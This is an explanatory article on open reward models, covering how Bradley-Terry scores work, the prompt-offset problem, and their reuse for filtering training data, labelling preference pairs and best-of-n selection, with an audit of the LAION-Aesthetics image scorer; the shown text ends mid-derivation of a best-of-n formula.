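# Open Reward Models Reused as Data Filters, Rankers and Judges

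## What a reward model learns and what its score means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, meant to reflect how much people would prefer that answer. Groups that build chatbots train reward models to score the chatbot's answers, then adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well. Many of these groups also publish the reward model's weights (its learned parameters), so that anyone can download and run it. Other people now use these open reward models for different jobs, such as dropping weak examples from training data, choosing the best of several answers, or comparing one language model with another. The output in every job is a single number, such as 2.7, but the training data give that number less meaning than some of the jobs require.

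Reward models were originally used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer trains a language model, the policy, to earn high scores. Before that step, the policy has usually learned by imitating good answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that imitation is limited because good demonstrations are expensive and qualities such as tone or safety rarely have one correct answer. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. But reinforcement learning needs a score for every new answer the policy generates, far more than annotators could supply. Developers therefore collect a limited set of human comparisons, train a reward model to predict them, and use the reward model to score the rest.

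### From preference pairs to a score

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the answer that an annotator, either a person or another AI, preferred. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, a user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer.

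Lambert describes the most common reward model design in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. Developers add a layer with one output to an existing language model. The network processes the prompt followed by the answer. The score, written r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y, is the output at the answer's last token (a token is a word or part of a word).

To connect scores with labels, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e to the power r lets the scores take any value, positive or negative, and the share becomes

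P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training then makes the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)).

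The loss is 0.69 when both answers in a pair score the same, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2, so badly misordered pairs change the weights most. Lambert adds that developers typically train on the data only once, because further passes overfit.

A gap between two scores therefore measures how reliably annotators would pick one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. If everyone prefers the version of a letter with one typo corrected, the formula implies a large gap between two nearly identical letters. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which one answer beats a good reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. A person would notice little difference between the two, but under a standard form of RLHF the raw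 scores would multiply the odds of the second answer relative to the first by ten.

Some developers have tried to account for how strongly one answer is preferred to another. Meta's Llama 2 team added a margin to the loss, which required a larger score gap for stronger preferences. According to Lambert, the team dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) describes another attempt, in which the developers of INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B had GPT-4o judge how much better each chosen answer was and weighted the pairs accordingly.

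### The prompt offset

Take all the answers to one prompt and add the same constant, c(x), to their scores. The gap between any two of them stays where it was:

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The loss depends only on the gaps between scores for responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of those scores does not change it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) state in *Helping or Herding?* that every reward model therefore has a family of equivalents that fit the preference data equally well and differ by a constant for each prompt. This constant, the prompt offset, can vary from prompt to prompt.

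A trained reward model scores the responses to each prompt around some particular level. That level comes from the starting weights, the architecture and whatever the model learned about prompts during training, and the preference labels don't constrain it. If a poem gets 3 and a piece of code gets 1, the poem may be the better answer to its prompt, or the model may score poems two points higher in general.

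*InfAlign* (2024) gives some idea of how uneven scores are in practice. It used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 answers to each of 10 random prompts, then plotted the scores against the answers' ranks within each prompt. With perfect calibration, every prompt's points would have fallen on the same diagonal. Most were well off it, by amounts that varied with the prompt. Some of that variation could reflect differences in quality, since a policy answers some questions better than others, and the plot does not separate those differences from the per-prompt offset in the scores.

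Each way of fixing the offset introduces its own convention. Eisenstein and colleagues needed to fix it because they were combining several reward models, for example by taking the median score, which is meaningless if each model has its own offset. They added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the pair's midpoint towards zero. This makes the models comparable with one another, but it does not recover a common scale of quality across prompts, because a prompt with two poor answers is centred on zero just like a prompt with two good ones.

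Wang, Nagpal and colleagues subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. This cancels any offset shared by answers to that prompt and leaves the model's log-odds that the answer beats the reference, which has a definite meaning as long as the user knows what the reference was. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as references. For helpfulness, they drew 64 answers to each prompt from the policy and used the estimated 85th-percentile score as the reference, which takes much more computation than scoring one answer.

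A more basic remedy would be to collect labels that compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows this. With enough of these comparisons, the data would determine the offsets relative to one another, leaving only a single constant undetermined for the whole model. The paper also argues that such pairs tend to differ more in quality, which makes their labels more reliable. But it is not obvious to me what it means for an annotator to prefer an answer about tax law to one about soup.

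Even with the offset settled, score units differ between models. *reward-lens* (2026) compared two open reward models on the same pairs and found typical gaps of 4 to 10 points for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 4 corresponds to a predicted 98% agreement among annotators, and a gap of 10 to more than 99.99%. People seldom agree that often, and *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on accuracy for some older preference test sets at 60 to 70% because annotators disagree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends a separate calibration step when a probability is needed, for instance to decide whether an answer is safe to release.

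### Models trained on absolute ratings

Developers can also train on ratings of single answers. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an open dataset from NVIDIA, annotators grade each answer from 0 to 4 on several attributes. For helpfulness, 4 means the answer fully matches the spirit of the request, 2 means it helps in part but misses the overall goal, and 0 means it is useless. The reward model learns to predict these grades by minimizing squared error. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt moves accurate predictions away from their grades and raises the loss. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on such pointwise labels do not have the offset problem.

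Ratings also contain information that is lost when developers convert them into pairs. A pair of answers graded 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair graded 2 and 3. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), which trains a model on both kinds of data at once, proves that reducing the error on ratings also lowers an upper bound on the error in ordering pairs. The converse does not hold, because the offset can make a model's ratings wrong by any amount even when it orders every pair correctly.

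NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which predicts absolute scores for five attributes (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) that users can combine in a weighted sum. NVIDIA found that this approach separated real helpfulness from mere length better than pairwise training did. It also had the language model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct answer both synthetic prompts and prompts from real users. The answers to the synthetic prompts had higher average helpfulness scores, so NVIDIA concluded that those prompts were easier. That is a reasonable inference from absolute scores, but it also shows that the score can be a misleading measure of an example's worth, because an answer can score well simply by meeting an easy prompt.

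ArmoRM, introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), is trained on both ratings and preference pairs. The team froze a Bradley-Terry reward model built on Llama-3 8B and fitted a linear layer that predicts ratings on 19 objectives from eight datasets. Ratings on most objectives rose with verbosity, so they subtracted enough of the verbosity rating from each to remove the correlation. A small second network, the gating layer, sets the weight of each objective from the prompt alone, so safety can dominate when the request is dangerous and helpfulness when it is a maths problem. They trained this layer on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

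ArmoRM's final score is a weighted average of absolute ratings. The weights change from prompt to prompt, and they are learned from preference pairs that never compare responses to different prompts. It is therefore more reasonable to treat the individual ratings as absolute than to treat the final score that way.

Reward models with similar names can be trained differently. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward* combines Bradley-Terry training with regression on ratings, while *Llama 3.3 Nemotron 70B Reward* uses a scaled version of Bradley-Terry. NVIDIA warns in both model cards (the documentation published with the weights) that scores can rank answers to the same prompt but not answers to different prompts.

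### What each reuse needs from the score

A reward model is reused when people other than its developers run it, or when anyone, including its developers, applies it to a policy or purpose outside its original training. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) is an example of both. It uses ArmoRM off the shelf to guide a search for privacy-protecting rewrites of a text, scoring every candidate. Developers sometimes intend their models to be reused. For example, NVIDIA released Nemotron-4-340B-Reward partly so that others could filter and rank synthetic data with it.

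Best-of-n requires the least of a reward model, which only has to score the right answer above the others. The user generates n answers to one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. An offset that depends only on the prompt is the same for all n answers, so it doesn't affect which one is kept.

The offset does not cancel when comparing answers to different prompts, as filtering usually does. Lambert has a toy example with five prompts and four answers to each, all scored between 0.2 and 0.9. Keeping the best answer to each prompt gives five examples. Keeping the five best answers overall includes two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Adding 1 to every score for the fifth prompt would not change the Bradley-Terry training loss. The first rule would still keep the same answers, but the second would keep all four answers to the fifth prompt and only one other.

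A reward-model judge compares language models by averaging the scores of their answers over many prompts. The offset cancels out of the difference between two models' averages only when both models answer the same prompts. Even then, a few prompts with very large score gaps can outweigh many with small ones. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also report a win rate, the share of prompts on which one model's answer outscores the other's, which depends only on the order of the two scores.

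### Similar tools

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade an answer or choose between two, often with a written explanation. The user can change its criteria by rewriting the prompt, whereas a conventional reward model's criteria are fixed in its weights. Lambert reports that LLM judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks but are cheaper to set up and widely used. Generative reward models blur the distinction between the two. For example, NVIDIA fine-tuned Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle to score how well an answer fulfils a principle the user writes.

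Verifiers check an answer against a known solution, for instance by comparing the final number in a maths problem. They don't need a model of human preference, but they work only where a solution is known. Outcome reward models also assess correctness rather than preference. They learn from answers marked correct or incorrect and estimate the probability of correctness at each token. Lambert warns that some papers use the same name for a Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, which outputs an ordinary preference score. Process reward models grade each step in a chain of reasoning.

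Text-quality classifiers rate a document, typically a web page, without a prompt, and developers use them to select text for the first stage of training. An evaluation metric, such as accuracy or win rate, summarises a language model's performance over a whole test. A reward model is not a metric, but its scores can be used to calculate one.

Some chat models can also double as reward models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and Lambert and colleagues give the formula for the reward implicit in the result:

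r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained policy gives to the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the model it started from, and β is a constant. The last term is a prompt offset, which depends only on the prompt and so cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt.

### Open releases and their use

The early open reward models were mostly small. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven of them, including UltraRM, Starling, LLM-Blender's PairRM and three models from the OpenAssistant project, the largest of which has about 7 billion parameters. PairRM has only 400 million. It takes two answers together and predicts which is better instead of scoring each separately, so it is strictly a preference model, not a reward model. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, this design can represent the preferences of people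 who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

In 2024 Lambert and colleagues launched RewardBench, a benchmark with a public leaderboard, and evaluated more than 80 models on it. The models' training sets differed greatly in size. InternLM2-7B-Reward was trained on more than 2.4 million preference pairs, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 on about 80,000. The underlying language models varied less. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined ten open reward models from the September 2025 leaderboard, and all ten were derived from Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 series.

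Skywork-Reward-V2 followed in July 2025. *Open Rubric System* (2026) compared its 8-billion-parameter Llama version with older open models on one public preference test and two in-house sets labelled by human evaluators. The Llama version averaged 73.5%, against 60.0% for Skywork's earlier 27-billion-parameter model, but on question answering the older InternLM2-20B-Reward scored higher, at 67.8% to 64.0%.

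NVIDIA's 2026 reward models are generative and much larger. *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (NVIDIA, 2026), released in March, takes a conversation and two candidate answers and produces a helpfulness score for each, plus a score that ranks them. NVIDIA used it in the RLHF training of Nemotron 3 Super. In June, NVIDIA (2026) released a successor that also accepts principles from the user, and used it for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

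Downloads point to smaller and older models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez recorded 30-day totals from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, on 27 July 2026:

| Reward model | Parameters | RewardBench score | Downloads in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 8 billion | 92.8 | 77,305 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 8 billion | 90.5 | 42,101 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 7 billion | 87.6 | 634 |
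| Eurus-RM-7B | 7 billion | 83.2 | 437 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 70 billion | 95.0 | 84 |

Two models from 2024 account for 99% of the downloads in the table, and the one with the highest benchmark score has almost none. Size probably explains part of that, since a 70-billion-parameter model is expensive to run over a large dataset, but it cannot explain why two 7-billion-parameter models also have so few. Habit and visibility may matter as much. Download counts are also only a rough guide to use, because an automated pipeline can fetch the same weights every night, while a company that copied them to its own servers in 2024 can keep using them without downloading them again. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not include Skywork-Reward-V2 among the 27 models they studied, so their figures don't show how many users have moved to it.

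## Filtering and labelling training data

Developers who build a training set for a chatbot often start with far more text than they want to use. The prompts may come from logs of real conversations or from another language model, and many of the answers are repetitive, vague or wrong. An open reward model can score every answer. Developers then use the scores to drop answers below a threshold, keep the top answer to each prompt, drop a whole prompt when its answers score badly, or label one answer as preferred and another as rejected for preference training.

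Suppose a reward model gives two answers to prompt A scores of 3 and 1, and two answers to prompt B scores of -1 and -3. The gap is 2 for both prompts, so the predicted preference for the higher-scoring answer is equally strong in both cases. A threshold of 0 nevertheless keeps both answers to A and drops both answers to B. Adding 4 to both B scores would not change the loss on preference pairs, but it would change what some of the rules keep:

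| Rule | With the original scores | After adding 4 to both B scores |
|---|---|---|
| Keep answers that score above 0 | Both A answers, no B answers | All four answers |
| Keep the top answer to each prompt | One answer to each prompt | The same answers |
| Drop prompts whose worst answer scores below 0 | Prompt A only | Both prompts |
| Label the best answer preferred and the worst rejected | One pair for each prompt | The same pairs |

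The threshold may still be right, since the answers to B could be poor, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell. Subtracting the score of a reference answer to each prompt would remove the offset. If the references scored 2 for A and -2 for B, the adjusted scores would be 1 and -1 for both prompts, and a threshold of 0 would keep one answer to each.

### Dropping answers below a threshold

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried both a plain threshold and a version with reference answers in *Magpie*. To generate their data, they gave Llama 3 chat models only the marker that opens a user's turn, and each model continued by writing a plausible user question. They then sent the question back to the same model for an answer. The 70-billion-parameter model produced a million conversations this way, and the 8-billion-parameter model three million.

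They scored the answers with an open reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. One rule kept answers scoring above -12, a cut-off they set by experiment. They suggest this kind of rule for removing failures such as repetitions and refusals. The other rule kept an example if its answer scored higher than the Llama 3 base model's answer to the same prompt.

The team never tested either rule alone. All their filters also removed near-duplicate prompts, and most used quality or difficulty labels from another language model. Most ended by keeping only the longest answers. On the million conversations from the larger model, the simplest filter removed near-duplicates and answers that scored -12 or lower, then kept the 300,000 longest remaining answers.

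To compare datasets, the team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each one and tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for a judge's tendency to favour longer answers, was 21.7% with 300,000 unfiltered conversations, 23.9% with the simplest filter and 24.2% with the unfiltered million. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult user queries, the scores were 15.9, 18.3 and 16.7. The filter did about as well as the full million with less than a third of the data, but the length rule may explain part of this result.

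Two of the other filters differed only in their reward rule, with one using the plain threshold and the other the reference-answer version. The plain threshold did slightly better against GPT-4 Turbo (25.2% to 24.2%), and the reference-answer version did better against Llama-3-8B-Instruct (52.4% to 50.5%). With standard deviations above one point, neither rule is clearly better. Removing the offset may have made little difference here because the other steps did most of the selecting. A filter that used the plain threshold with strict quality and difficulty labels, and no length rule, kept 338,000 of the million conversations.

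Threshold filtering is now a documented use of NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's data-preparation software. NVIDIA's *Reward Models*, part of the documentation for version 26.02, lists two supported models. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward returns the five attribute scores described earlier, and a 34-billion-parameter model returns helpfulness, correctness and coherence. In the sample call, an answer about what to see in Paris scores 1.6 for helpfulness, 1.6 for correctness and 3.3 for coherence. A filter requiring a helpfulness score of 2 would drop this answer, perhaps rightly, since it trails off after two sentences. Users choose the cut-off, and the documentation gives no typical figure for the amount of data kept and no comparison with unfiltered data.

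A grading scale with written definitions makes a cut-off easier to interpret. *FineInstructions* (2026), which turns pre-training documents into questions and answers, uses Flow Judge, a 3.8-billion-parameter judge model, to grade each pair from 1 to 5. A grade of 1 means the answer is irrelevant or off-topic, and 5 means it addresses the query without vague, repetitive or extraneous material. The pipeline keeps pairs graded 4 or higher, which in practice also removes malformed questions and answers that the source document doesn't support. Flow Judge is an LLM judge that grades against these definitions, not a pairwise reward model, so the cut-off has the same stated meaning for every prompt, though hard questions may still get lower grades than easy ones.

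### Keeping the top answer to each prompt

In rejection sampling, a developer generates new answers, scores them with a reward model and fine-tunes the original model on the best ones. A book chapter from Manning traces the name to a statistical technique of drawing samples from a simple distribution and accepting those that pass a test. The chapter also calls the method underdocumented, which may help explain why published comparisons with unfiltered data are hard to find.

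When the developer keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, the selection is the same as in best-of-n, except that the winner becomes training data. With eight answers per prompt, the rule discards seven of them but keeps every prompt, so the mix of prompts stays the same. The style of the answers can still change. If a reward model gives higher scores to long answers with bullet points, the rule will favour such answers for every prompt. It also keeps one answer per prompt even when all eight are bad.

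*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) used INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B to choose target answers for training on reasoning questions. The researchers generated several solutions to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. They were comparing ways of generating questions, and the same question-generation method performed best with these target answers as with those from other sources. This gives little evidence about whether the reward model chose better solutions than a random draw would have.

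### Dropping whole prompts

Some prompts are so garbled or vague that choosing among their answers can't make them useful. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) developed Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), a method for finding such prompts. They assumed that a bad prompt leads to some very bad answers and a wide spread in quality. They took 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 64 answers to each, and scored the answers with ArmoRM. They then made a preference pair from the best and worst answers to each prompt.

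The filter kept a prompt only if it passed three tests, each with its cut-off at the median. The worst answer had to score higher than the typical worst answer, it had to be longer, and it had to trail the best answer by a smaller gap. Only 4,538 prompts survived. The team then trained the same Llama model on the surviving pairs with DPO, and repeated the experiment with a larger model and with other sources of scores:

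| Prompts, scorer and trained model | Prompts kept | AlpacaEval 2, unfiltered to filtered | Arena-Hard, unfiltered to filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, ArmoRM, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,538 of 20,000 | 48.4 to 57.8 | 37.9 to 43.1 |
| WildChat, ArmoRM, Llama 3.3 70B | 17,725 of 40,000 | 54.3 to 67.7 | 70.5 to 82.9 |
| WildChat, LLM judge, Llama 3.1 8B | 5,999 of 16,837 | 40.1 to 44.3 | 41.1 to 42.5 |
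| HelpSteer2, human ratings, Llama 3.1 8B | 5,081 of 10,161 | 25.2 to 34.6 | 26.8 to 35.0 |

The reward scores don't explain all of these large gains from removing data. On HelpSteer2, the best setting used only the length of the rejected answer, not the ratings. On WildChat, filtering by the score and length of the worst answer, without the gap, kept 6,762 prompts and reached 57.1% on AlpacaEval 2. Adding the gap raised that by less than a point. Although the filter selected prompts with long rejected answers, the resulting model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were slightly shorter on average than those of the model trained on all 20,000 prompts.

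Filtering also reduced the share of prompts that both GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct rated as low quality, from 22.9% to 8.9%. The team had the same two models answer each prompt three times, and counted the prompt as unsafe if any answer was a refusal on safety grounds. By that definition, 12.27% of the original prompts were unsafe. Filtering only on the score of the worst answer cut this to 0.04%, and the full method cut it to zero.

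The filter was not designed to find unsafe prompts, but it removes many of them because they provoke refusals, which are usually short and score badly. Yu and colleagues suggest that this might make models safer, but they leave safety evaluations to future work. It might also make models less safe, because a policy trained on the remaining prompts gets almost no practice at deciding when to refuse. A developer who looked only at the benchmark gains would not notice a change in safety.

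Filtering out prompts with large score gaps also removed some questions about coding, software and other technical subjects. The team notes that these prompts are not necessarily bad, but suggests that many leave out details, which makes the answers vary more. Even without them, the 8-billion-parameter model's coding score rose from 37.1 to 41.4 on WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests.

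### The topic shift under a single threshold

RIP's test on the worst answer compares scores across prompts, so it has the same weakness as the threshold in the example above. Yu and colleagues ran into this problem in *CoT-Self-Instruct* when they applied the same idea to prompts written by a language model. They sorted existing prompts into eight categories, including storytelling, programming and business, and had the model plan and write new prompts in the style of pairs of existing ones. For each new prompt, they generated several answers, scored them with the open reward model Athene-RM-8B, and used the lowest score as the prompt's score.

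Applying a single threshold to all the new prompts shifted the mix of topics, because each category had its own distribution of scores. Some of the difference in scores may have reflected real differences in quality, since a policy can be worse at programming than at storytelling. But the filter, which was meant to select good prompts, also determined each topic's share of the training set.

They fixed this by comparing prompts only within small groups. They drew 5,000 pairs of existing prompts, with both prompts in a pair from the same category, and generated 32 new prompts from each pair. From each group of 32, they kept the prompt whose worst answer scored highest, which left 5,000 of the 160,000 new prompts. Because each pair contributes exactly one prompt, a category can't lose its share by having low scores. However, offsets can still differ among the 32 prompts in a group and affect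 which one is kept.

This method preserves the topic mix of the pairs, which came from about 4,000 WildChat prompts that RIP had already filtered with global cut-offs. If that filter had left a topic underrepresented, the topic would also be underrepresented in the new prompts. A developer who wanted WildChat's original mix would have to sample pairs to match the topic proportions in the unfiltered log.

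The benefit was smaller than RIP's original results might suggest. The team averaged scores from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, using two GPT-4 models as judges for each. Filtering the generated prompts raised the average from 53.9 to 54.7, although the Arena-Hard scores fell under both judges. Filtering human-written prompts raised the average more, from 46.8 to 50.7, which the team attributes to human prompts being noisier.

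For reasoning questions with a definite answer, the team compared the reward model with a simpler check, which kept a question only if the most common answer among several new solutions matched the one generated with the question. Filtering with INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B kept 2,419 of 5,000 questions and raised average accuracy on four maths and science tests from 53.0% to 56.2%. The simpler check kept 2,926 questions and raised accuracy to 57.2%. The difference is small, but the check did at least as well without a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

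### Labelling preferred and rejected answers

Preference training methods such as DPO need pairs of answers, and a reward model can label them much faster than people can. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduces a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. For its training data, the model about to be trained wrote five answers to each prompt taken from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. PairRM scored the answers, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. Xu and colleagues followed the same pattern for Magpie.

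They later replaced PairRM with ArmoRM. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before preference training, 44.7% with PairRM's labels and 53.7% with ArmoRM's. They changed two of SimPO's settings at the same time, so the new labels may not explain all of the last 9-point gain. But they also tried eight other training methods on both sets of labels, and all eight did better with ArmoRM's, by between 1 and 11 points, so the labels probably account for much of the gain.

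General benchmarks of chat quality can miss losses elsewhere. The same model improved on AlpacaEval 2, but its score on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, fell from 68.7% before preference training to 50.7% after SimPO with PairRM's labels and 55.7% with ArmoRM's. The labels may not be the main cause, because some other training methods lowered the score much less on the same pairs, and adding an imitation term to SimPO brought the ArmoRM version back to 64.1%.

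Xu and colleagues used ArmoRM in the same way on 100,000 Magpie prompts, with five answers each. They had already trained a model on a filtered dataset generated by a 70-billion-parameter model, and preference training on the ArmoRM pairs raised its win rate from 25.1% to 50.1%. RIP's pairs also came from ArmoRM, so the same 8-billion-parameter reward model selected the preferred answers in all three projects. The SimPO team published its ArmoRM-labelled dataset, which Hugging Face lists at about 61,800 rows, so others can train on the labels without running ArmoRM.

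The prompt offset has no effect on these labels. However, the rule produces a pair even when all five answers are equally good, and small differences in length or formatting may then determine which one wins. To limit the effect of length, *CoT-Self-Instruct* combines Athene-RM-8B's score with a length term, so that the shorter answer wins when two scores are close. The term was added because the paper's generated prompts led to longer answers, and preference training can lengthen answers further.

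### Evidence on length, topic, style and diversity

Few controlled studies measure how reward-model filtering changes the length, topic, style and diversity of text. A controlled test would filter a collection with a reward model and compare the result with a random sample of the same size from that collection. Magpie's comparison holds the number of conversations fixed but combines several rules, including one that selects for length. RIP's counts of unsafe and low-quality prompts are closer to such a test because they isolate the effect of each rule, but they cover only those two properties.

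Research on other filters suggests that the diversity of filtered data is worth checking. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) filtered generated text using a model's own beliefs about which claims were true. The remaining text was generally less diverse, judging by how easily it compressed and how many of its four-word sequences were unique. *SPARQ* (2025) compared filters for synthetic reasoning problems while keeping the training set the same size. Selecting for quality helped on problems similar to the training data, selecting for diversity helped on less familiar ones, and selecting for both worked best overall. Neither paper set out to study preference reward models, so the size of the effect for them is unclear.

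### The LAION-Aesthetics audit

The fullest study of what a published scorer removes is *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026), which audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, an open model that rates how attractive an image looks on a scale of 1 to 10. Unlike a language reward model, it takes no prompt, and it learned from ratings instead of preference pairs. But developers use it as they use language reward models, to drop training examples that score below a threshold. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, used it to select images on which Stability AI trained the first versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Researchers also use it as an evaluation metric.

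The audit began with about 1.2 billion web images with English captions that the predictor had scored at 4.5 or higher. About 625,000 scored at least 6.5, a cut-off researchers often use for high-quality images. The team compared the captions and sources of the images on either side of this cut-off. It then ran the predictor on two art collections with better records: 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern western art.

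For captions, the team used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a term appears among the high-scoring images with how often it appears overall:

PMI = log [P(term | score of at least 6.5) / P(term)].

A positive value means the term is more common among high-scoring images than chance would predict. Terms for women had the highest value of any identity group tested and appeared in the captions of 15,706 high-scoring images. Images whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely than average to score high. "Gay" appeared in 102 high-scoring images' captions, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9 and "non-binary" in none. Images whose captions mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to score high, and those mentioning Jews or Muslims were less likely.

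These figures are limited evidence of how the predictor behaves, because they show which captions accompany high-scoring images and the predictor never reads captions. If people write "woman" mostly under portraits, and the predictor rates portraits highly, the word will be associated with high scores even if the predictor scores similar portraits of men and women alike. People also leave out of captions what they take for granted. The audit found higher values for Asian and African terms than for "Caucasian" or "European", but Taylor and colleagues point out that people often don't mention when someone in a picture is white. "White" and the terms for Latinos had the same PMI of -0.95, yet "white" appeared in the captions of 9,617 high-scoring images and the Latino terms in only 26. Many of those 9,617 may describe a white dress or wall. The comparison also starts at a score of 4.5, so it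 can't show what LAION's first cut removed.

The art collections have records of department, style and artist, so they don't depend on captions. Only 177 of the Metropolitan Museum's images scored 6.5 or higher, and they were mostly western paintings and Japanese woodblock prints. The museum's departments differed widely:

| Museum department | Images | Median score | Images at 6.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
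| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor favours western and Japanese art, but acknowledge that it may partly favour flat, figurative pictures over objects. The table gives the second explanation a lot of support. European sculpture and decorative arts have almost the same median as the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art scores lowest. Whichever explanation is right, a dataset filtered at 6.5 would lose nearly everything from several traditions, but a developer would need to know the cause to fix the problem.

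WikiArt gives clearer evidence of a preference for realism, because it consists mostly of pictures. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images scoring 6.5 or higher. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored that high. Nearly all the works by Édouard Cortès, a painter of Paris street scenes, did so (208 of 214), compared with one of Picasso's 762 and none of Dalí's 479.

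The audit also traced the ratings used to train the predictor. About 60% of the training images were photographs from DPChallenge, an English-language photography contest site, where members rated them between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% were AI-generated images rated by volunteers, and the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of those ratings. The remaining 6% were images containing logos and text, rated by 18 people. Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, built the predictor himself. He chose its design by looking at the results, and gave the three datasets equal weight because that best suited what he called his "subjective taste".

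The contest ratings have a problem similar to the prompt offset. DPChallenge members judged each photograph against others on the same theme, so their scores were comparable only within a contest. The researchers who first collected the ratings found that photographs on negative themes, such as fear, tended to receive lower scores. The predictor learned from average scores without the themes, so it may rate a frightening photograph lower because of its subject.

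## Picking the best of several answers

A developer can also use an open reward model while a chatbot is running. With best-of-n, the policy writes n answers to the user's prompt, and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. The developer doesn't need the policy's weights, so the method also works with a commercial model that only returns text. Each answer delivered requires n generations and n scorings.

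The prompt offset does no harm here, since it is the same for all n answers. Doubling all the scores also changes nothing, because best-of-n uses only their order. But that order can be wrong, and as n grows, the result depends more and more on the order of the few answers at the top.

### How far selection moves the output

Suppose no two answers have the same score. For a given answer y, let F(y) be the probability that an answer from the policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only if all n answers do. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use this to give the probability of each answer under best-of-n:

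P(best-of-n returns y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

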